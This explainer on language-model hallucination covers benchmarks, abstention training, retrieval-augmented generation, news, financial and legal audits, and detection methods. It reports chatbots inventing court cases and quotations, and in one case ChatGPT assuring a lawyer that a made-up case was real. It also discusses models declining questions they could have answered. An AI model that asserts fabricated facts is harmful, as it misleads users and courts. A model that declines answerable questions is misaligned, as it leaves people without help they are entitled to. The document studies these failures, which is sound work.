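A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its index of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but note that no model came close to doing this. Even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

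The rate can also rise when a model learns more. Two models might each answer 20 out of 100 questions wrongly. If the first gets 40 right, its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 60 it didn't get right, or 33%. If the second gets 60 right, its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, even though it made no more false statements. The rate is therefore most informative alongside accuracy.

### The standing in late 2026

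In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected questions with errors, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

The leading results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are the reasoning settings. The wrong and unanswered shares, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are approximate because they are calculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

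| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon reach the same index in different ways. Fable 5.1 answers nearly everything and has the highest accuracy in the table, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Argon doesn't answer about half of the questions, and about 4% of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable 5.1 may suit someone who can easily check its answers, but Argon would be safer for anyone else.

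Secondary sources disagree about Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes that figure to version 1.1, while other sites give 11.4%. Artificial Analysis reports 11% for Carbon on version 1.1 with high reasoning, and in the same sentence gives 4% for its predecessor, Argon. Voss probably attributed Argon's rate to Carbon. Carbon's rate was the second lowest of any model at the time.

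In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second in accuracy on version 1.1. Their high accuracy doesn't show how often they guess, as the result for Fable 5.1 illustrates.

The current Intelligence Index penalizes guessing on this test. Accuracy makes up 10% of the total score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. The two imaginary models from before both know 60 of 100 answers. The one that declines the rest gets 11 points, 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. The one that guesses gets 6.4 points for its 64 correct answers and none for avoiding hallucination, because its other 36 answers are all wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version of the index, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55, so a difference of 4.6 points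 could change the order at the top.

But this is the only one of the nine tests in the index with a separate score for avoiding wrong answers. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, collects a confidence score from the model with each answer, but only the number of correct answers counts toward the index, so a model can still raise its score by guessing.

### Knowing more or declining more

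A model can make fewer false statements by learning more answers or by declining more questions. Results on the original version of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis used until the fall of 2026, show both. The September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The wrong and unanswered shares again follow from the formulas.

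| Model | Date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov. 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sept. 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov. 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Sept. 2026 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |

Wrong answers fell by 30 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly because the newer model answered more questions correctly. Correct answers rose by 24 points, and unanswered or partly answered questions rose by only 6. Google's Argon gave about a fifth as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro but also slightly fewer correct ones, so its improvement came entirely from declining to answer more often.

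Carbon then improved on Argon while declining fewer questions. On version 1.1, its accuracy was 10 points higher and its index was 54, up from Argon's 46, even though its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. Carbon would look worse than Argon if judged by hallucination rate alone.

A cautious model will also decline some questions it could have answered. Comparing Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, gives a rough idea of how many. In earlier standings from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of questions correctly and had an index of 33, which means it got about 22% wrong. Argon gave 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 5 fewer correct ones. If the two models knew equally much, Argon lost one correct answer for about every three errors it avoided. That is a good trade unless a correct answer does about three times as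 much good as an error does harm. But the models may not know the same things, so the number of questions that Argon wrongly declined could be higher or lower.

To measure directly whether a model declines too often, researchers could ask it the declined questions again and tell it to make its best guess. At a threshold of 0.75, the model was justified in declining if it got 20% of them right, but far too cautious if it got 90% right.

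### Training models to decline

Developers can change how often a model abstains without waiting for benchmarks to change. When OpenAI presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in September 2025, it compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

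A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model's accuracy was only 2 points lower, which suggests that it could have correctly answered few of the questions it declined. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

*TruthRL* (2025), by Wei and colleagues, does this with a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method has a model answer the same question several times, then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that a model answers a question eight times, with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The average is 0.125 with a right-or-wrong reward and −0.5 with the three-way reward:

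| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward, compared with average | Three-way reward, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.5 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. With the three-way reward, training encourages "I don't know" whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is again the threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues report that the three-way reward led to 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning across four tests of knowledge.

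A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model too cautious. If most of its answers are wrong early in training, "I don't know" gets a higher reward than nearly every other response, and the model may settle on it before learning to answer questions it could have got right. A larger penalty makes this more likely.

Another approach trains the model to say how sure it is and leaves the decision about whether to answer for later. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), had models give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is

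reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 gets −0.01. The model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. In their experiments, this improved calibration considerably without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

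This reward alone doesn't train a model to abstain, because a guess given with an honest, low confidence never loses points on average. But it lets developers set a different confidence threshold for each product. With the same model, a medical service could hide every answer with confidence below 0.95, and a quiz game could show them all.

Even a weak model can look reliable if it often declines to answer, as GPT-5 mini did in tests by Robertson and colleagues, but users who need an answer will notice when they don't get one.

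Declining to answer is less of a drawback if the chatbot can look up the missing information. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with outside tools, because a model that can detect that it lacks an answer can pass the question on. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of 26% means that it declined or only partly answered about three-quarters of the rest, which a system with web search could then look up.

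## Answering from retrieved documents

A chatbot that can look up a fact doesn't need to have learned it in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the language model uses them to write its answer. RAG needs only one document that contains a fact, so it can supply facts that appear in the training text only once or not at all. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when it works from a source. Chatbots with web search still make many errors, partly because the search can go wrong.

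### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks, "Is there a bird flu vaccine for people?" A typical system takes five steps:

1. The model turns the question into a search query, such as "H5N1 vaccine humans approved".
2. A search program looks for matching passages on the web or in a company's own files.
3. The program copies the best passages into the prompt, each with a number, and adds an instruction to answer from them.
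4. The model writes the answer one token at a time, as it would without the passages.
5. After a claim, the model writes the number of a passage, and the program turns that number into a link.

A simple way to find matching passages is to look for shared words and give rare words more weight:

weight = occurrences in the passage × log(all passages / passages containing the word)

In a collection of a million passages, a word that appears in 900,000 of them gets a weight of 0.1 per occurrence (using natural logarithms), while a word that appears in 100 gets 9.2. "H5N1" therefore counts far more than "the". Many newer systems use a neural network to turn the query and each passage into vectors, then choose the passages whose vectors point in the direction closest to the query's. These systems can match "avian influenza" to "bird flu", although the two phrases share no words.

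The model predicts the citation number like any other token. Unless the developer adds a separate check, nothing ensures that the cited passage supports the sentence. Users can follow the link, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they do (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines the two designs that Britz compared in 2016. It searches a collection of existing text, as a retrieval-based chatbot does, and then composes new sentences, as a generative one does. The answer can fit the question and include recent news. But users see the model's wording instead of the text a person wrote, and the model can turn a correct passage into an incorrect sentence.

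### From restaurant tips to web search

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southern California released an early version of the idea in 2017. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop neural chatbots from giving empty replies. When told "Going to Kusakabe tonight", such a chatbot answered "Have a great time!", while a person recommended a dish. The chatbot had learned how people talk about restaurants, but social media conversations mention only a small fraction of the restaurants that exist.

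They trained a network on 23 million Twitter conversations and collected 1.1 million customer tips from Foursquare, a site for reviewing restaurants and other businesses. When a message named a business, a program found the tips about it and kept the ten that best matched the message, using word weights like those above. The network then combined the tips with the message:

weight of tip *i* = softmax(**u** · **m**ᵢ)

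new summary = **u** + sum of (weight of tip *i* × **c**ᵢ)

Here **u** is a vector that summarizes the message, and **m**ᵢ and **c**ᵢ are two vectors for tip *i*. The softmax turns scores into weights that sum to 1, as it does for token probabilities in a language model. Tips that suit the message get more weight, and the decoder generates the reply from the new summary. Human judges found the replies significantly more informative than those of an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network. Developers could also add new tips without retraining the whole system.

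This design blended all the tips into one list of numbers, so the network had no way to cite them. It also used them without checking their accuracy. Ghazvininejad and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "facts" were pieces of text somebody had written, which might be subjective or inaccurate.

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook. Their system searched Wikipedia and calculated the probability of an answer from several passages at once:

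p(answer | question) = sum over passages of p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Suppose someone asks in late May 2025 who the pope is, a few weeks after Leo XIV succeeded Francis. The search finds a recent news report and an old encyclopedia entry, and gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The model gives "Leo XIV" a probability of 0.95 after reading the news report and 0.05 after reading the encyclopedia entry. The total for "Leo XIV" is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. That leaves 0.59 for "Francis", so the system answers "Francis" even though it retrieved a report with the correct answer.

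Current chatbots usually skip this formula and put all the passages into one prompt. The model can then quote and cite the passages and compare their dates. It can also search again if the first results don't answer the question.

### Support and truth

Whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved documents is separate from whether it is true, so there are four possible outcomes. Real examples of all four come from Full Fact and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.

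| Outcome | What the chatbot wrote | What it cited |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | Grok rejected a false claim about a picture of burning ambulances. | Full Fact's article about the picture |
| Faithful to a source that is no longer true | In 2025, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. | A BBC article from 2006 |
| True but unsupported | ChatGPT wrote that Francis became pope in March 2013. | A Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster |
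| Neither | Perplexity quoted a spokesperson for Birmingham City Council. | A BBC article that doesn't contain the quotation, which the evaluators could not find anywhere else |

A reader who follows the link will find that the quotation was invented, but will miss the vaccine error unless they notice the date, because the article matches what Copilot wrote. That article was presumably correct in 2006. Other sources were never correct, such as the fake news articles that one Gemini model linked to in an answer claiming that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

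### Where the errors enter

Some errors begin with the search. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most of all. A chatbot that answers a question about Indian news from English-language pages may miss details that only the Hindi press reported.

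The search can also fail inside a single long document. The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* reports that finding the information is the bottleneck when models answer questions about companies' annual reports. In a follow-up study, the researchers tried GraphRAG. A language model first extracts the important facts from a report and links them in a network, for example a company to its divisions and each division to its revenue. An algorithm then divides the network into thematic groups, and the model summarizes each group. This should help with questions whose answers are scattered over many pages, though the model can make mistakes while building the network.

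If the search returns a false source, an answer faithful to it will be false too. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots failed to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after web search had become common. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames unreliable websites, some of which Russian operations set up to spread false claims. But part of the rise comes from chatbots answering more often. Among only the questions they answered, the share with false claims rose less, from about 26% to 35%.

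Chatbots did better in a later test. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly rejected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The test was small, but it shows that a chatbot can search the same web, propaganda included, and still recognize a false premise.

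Errors also arise when the model writes the answer. In the EBU study, Gemini claimed that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop the fentanyl trade. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although its source named the right speaker. Copilot wrote that Francis was the current pope and, in the same reply, that he had died on 21 April 2025. Francis must have appeared as pope many times in its training text, which probably outweighed the one date it had found.

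Finally, the model can attach the wrong link. When the broadcaster Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini cited a Radio France program as its source but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper. Gemini also presented the program, which was satire, as news.

### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues published *HALLUHARD* in February 2026 to measure how often citations support the claims attached to them. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. After each answer, another language model asked a follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns. Each question came with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

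For law, research and medicine, a program picked up to five claims from each answer and fetched the cited documents in full. GPT-5 mini then judged whether the reference was real and correctly cited, and whether it fully supported the claim. If either was not the case, the claim counted as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / all claims that could be checked

In programming, where answers seldom cite anything, a whole answer counted as a hallucination if it tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. These are the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

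| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did no better in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming.

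Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong in the research questions. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source which didn't support them:

| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| Same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
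| Same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references in both models, but for GPT-5.2 the share of claims that had correct references but were unsupported hardly changed. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. So a model could confirm that a paper exists and still have to guess what it contains. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages, which are easier to read, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

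A claim failed the test if the source supported only part of it, and a wrong year alone made a reference count as wrong. Some failed claims may be true, since the test measures whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. In a sample of just over 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the claims' contents. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the contents. This agreement is high enough to establish a drop from 84.0% to 29.6%, but not differences of a few points.

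Hallucination rates generally rose in later turns, except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to become narrower. Fan and colleagues suspect snowballing, because the whole conversation is in the model's prompt. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn of the research conversations came back later:

| Model, without search | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
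|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 4% |

A repeated reference doesn't prove that the model copied it from its earlier answer. A model that has learned a paper's title incorrectly might produce the same wrong title in a new conversation. Since most of the wrong references were never repeated, repetition can explain only part of the increase. To find out how much, researchers could correct the references after the first turn and see whether the later answers improve.

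In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models handled obscure things worse than invented ones. They often declined to answer questions about nonexistent artworks and papers but guessed at details of real ones that few people have written about. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess. By contrast, the models that Dasu and colleagues tested on invented software accepted most of it, perhaps because a made-up package name looks more familiar than a made-up painting.

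All the models in HalluHard date from August to December 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

### Audits of news answers

HalluHard uses deliberately hard questions, while other tests use questions that members of the public might ask. In one of these, the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact and opinion, and editorializing (adding a point of view that the source doesn't express).

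They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three, mostly because of sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

How often the answers had problems also depended on the question. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and in 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Chatbots had particular trouble with stories that were still changing, such as the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, because they mixed information from articles published on different days.

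The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links. Their prompts also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. But the broadcasters also reported an improvement: in the BBC's part of the study, 37% of the answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in a similar test six months earlier. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026.

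The closest thing to a successor is a test by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error.

For the before-and-after test described earlier, Full Fact chose its questions differently again, using claims that its reporters were already investigating. The test began in February 2026, and in August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. One entry can cover several chatbots. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of an airplane window as real, which counts as one entry. Of the 33 entries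 from before publication, 27 concern a picture or a video.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39. The companies also objected to the method, which used the programming interface instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that can't open the link has to guess what the picture shows. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then the published fact checks were available to the chatbot's search.

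After Full Fact published its article on the airplane window, every chatbot that had been wrong corrected itself. But Grok withdrew a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor.

### Audits of financial answers

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about British pensions, tax, debt and savings. The company asked each question five times and collected more than 10,000 answers. On average, the 17 models still in use gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports failure rates of 46% on the easiest questions, 88% on the hardest, 63% for free models and 49% for paid ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time.

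An answer counted as wrong if it lacked any figure, rule, warning or deadline that Saturn required. More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures and outdated rules for 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. Other categories may also include false statements, so these figures may understate the rate of falsehoods, but they are far below the 57% of answers that failed. Omitting a tax deadline can still be costly.

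Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it benefits if consumers distrust general chatbots. It also doesn't specify in its summary whether the models could search the web. If they couldn't, some of the outdated rules in their answers would be unsurprising.

Other evaluations have been more favorable. The British consumer organization Which? asked five free AI tools 15 common questions about money and marked each answer out of 100, with 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. It found the tools generally "pretty good" at searching the web and summarizing the results. An answer that left out one deadline might lose a few points from Which? but would fail Saturn's test. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey describes research on the results of following such advice. The advice encouraged people to save more and spread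 their investments, but often failed to adjust properly when someone lost their job.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

These tests differ in what they count and in what they call a failure:

| Test | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Mostly single claims | The reference is wrong or doesn't fully support the claim | 30% |
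| EBU | Answers | A journalist finds at least one significant problem | 45% |
| Forum AI, elections | Answers | Poor accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Saturn | Answers | Anything required is missing or wrong | 57% |
| Full Fact | Listed errors | A major error about a claim under investigation | 39 errors, no rate |

A chatbot's error rate is much higher when counted per answer than per claim. If 5% of its claims are false and the errors are independent, 40% of answers with ten claims will contain at least one false claim, as will 64% of answers with twenty. Longer answers therefore do worse in a test like the EBU's, even if each claim is just as reliable.

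The reported failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. From the same set of answers, the EBU could report a rate of 20% (significant problems with accuracy), 45% (significant problems of any kind) or 81% (any problem at all). Forum AI's election answers give 36% or 90%. These gaps are wider than most differences between models within one test.

The tests also use different questions. Full Fact asked about fresh rumors, for which reliable sources may not exist yet, while Which? chose common questions from search trends. Nobody has taken a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots and checked the answers in all these ways. Results can therefore show change over time only when the same test is repeated with the same questions and grading, as in the BBC's two rounds.

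### Invented court cases

The best-documented harm from false citations comes from lawyers' use of them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case behind the $5,000 fine mentioned earlier, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. In 2023, his lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that relied on several decisions ChatGPT had made up, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it had answered yes. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions.

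ChatGPT had written those citations from memory. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases didn't exist, and retrieval is best at preventing this kind of error. But lawyers have kept making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, and by late 2025 it held more than 500 cases from many countries. It includes only inventions that a court noticed and wrote about, so its count is a minimum. Like Full Fact's list, it can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI.

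Retrieval is less effective at preventing citations of real cases that don't support the argument. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search those companies' legal databases. Each tool hallucinated in 17% to 33% of its answers. Many of HalluHard's legal questions come from this study, and about a third of the legal claims by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 failed even with web search. Some of these failures are minor, such as a wrong page number. Others can mislead a court as badly as an invented case and are harder to catch, because an opposing lawyer who looks up the citation finds a real decision and has to read it to discover the error.

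## Detecting false claims and training against them

Developers can detect false claims in a model's answer, so that a program can remove them, look them up or warn the user. They can also change the model so that it makes fewer false claims. This often depends on detection, because developers who want to reward true answers need a way to recognize them, and any flaws in the detector carry over into the training.

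### Checking claims one by one

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so *FActScore* (2023) introduced a score based on "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the procedure as extracting the atomic facts from an answer, then checking each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of atomic facts that the source supports.

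Suppose a chatbot writes, "Charles Darwin, who was born in Shrewsbury in 1809, published *On the Origin of Species* in 1869." This sentence contains four atomic facts: Darwin was born in Shrewsbury, he was born in 1809, he published the book, and he published it in 1869. The source supports the first three, so the score is 75%.

The method assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are often wrong. A wrong drug dose lowers the score only as much as a wrong middle name, and a true statement that is missing from the source counts as an error. The score also measures only precision, the share of stated facts that are right. It doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, so a biography that states only one fact scores 100% if that fact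 is correct.

VeriScore, a successor from 2024, checks claims with a web search and takes some account of recall. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give the formula:

precision = S / all claims

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

VeriScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

S is the number of supported claims, and K is the number of correct claims expected in that subject area. If K is 20, an answer with five claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them correct, scores 0.89. But a single K can't suit every question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider choosing one too arbitrary and instead report the number of supported claims alongside precision.

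The checker can also make mistakes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check names, dates, citations and similar details. To test it, they inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. If 10 out of 100 details in an answer were false, a checker with these rates would flag about 8 of them and about 14 of the 90 true ones.

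Claim checking is also slow. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check each answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once, but checking each answer still requires web searches and a second large model.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

Sampling methods don't need a source. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, because a model that is guessing will probably guess differently each time. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

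1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. A program calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups.

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p(group) × ln p(group)

Here p(group) is the probability of getting an answer with that meaning. If the program can't see the model's probabilities, it can use the share of the answers in each group instead. Suppose a model answers five times when asked when *On the Origin of Species* came out:

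| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "It came out in 1859." | 1859 |
| "Darwin published it in 1859." | 1859 |
| "The year was 1859." | 1859 |
| "In 1869." | 1869 |
| "It first appeared in 1872." | 1872 |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 1.61 if each meant something different. Without the grouping step, it would be 1.61 here too, because no two answers use the same words.

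Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for having the model judge whether its answer was true. The models tested were early ones, such as LLaMA 2.

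The program can put answers that agree into different groups. One model, asked about the launch of a British broadcaster's digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program grouped these separately and flagged a correct answer. Long answers also take more work, because the program has to split them into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer those questions again.

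In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying idea on a larger scale. Ten small models answered each of 200 questions 150 times, and a program converted the answers into vectors. Correct answers to a question tended to lie closer together than false ones. The researchers included only questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, so they did not test misconceptions that a model repeats every time.

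### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that makes a prediction from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to estimate the probability that a token belongs to a false detail:

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

The vector **h** contains the activations for that token near the end of the network. Training sets **w** and b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. The training labels came from Claude's web searches, but the finished probe needs no searches or repeated answers. It can flag a doubtful name while the model is still writing, with almost no extra computation.

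On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. This rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers reached 0.71. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones.

Probes on one model also detected false details in text that other models had written. Part of what they detect must therefore be how plausible the text is to the model processing it, rather than that model's uncertainty about its own writing.

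Probes also require access to the model's activations, which most customers of commercial chatbots don't have. The labels they learn from are imperfect. In a sample of 50, a human checker agreed with Claude's labels 84% of the time. These probes learned from names, dates and similar details, so they may miss a false claim that connects two real people, although they did detect wrong answers in mathematics.

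### Errors the model repeats

If a model answers "1869" all five times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as if it had answered "1859" five times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors remained about as common or became slightly more so.

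They then tested detection methods on four models and two sets of short questions. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
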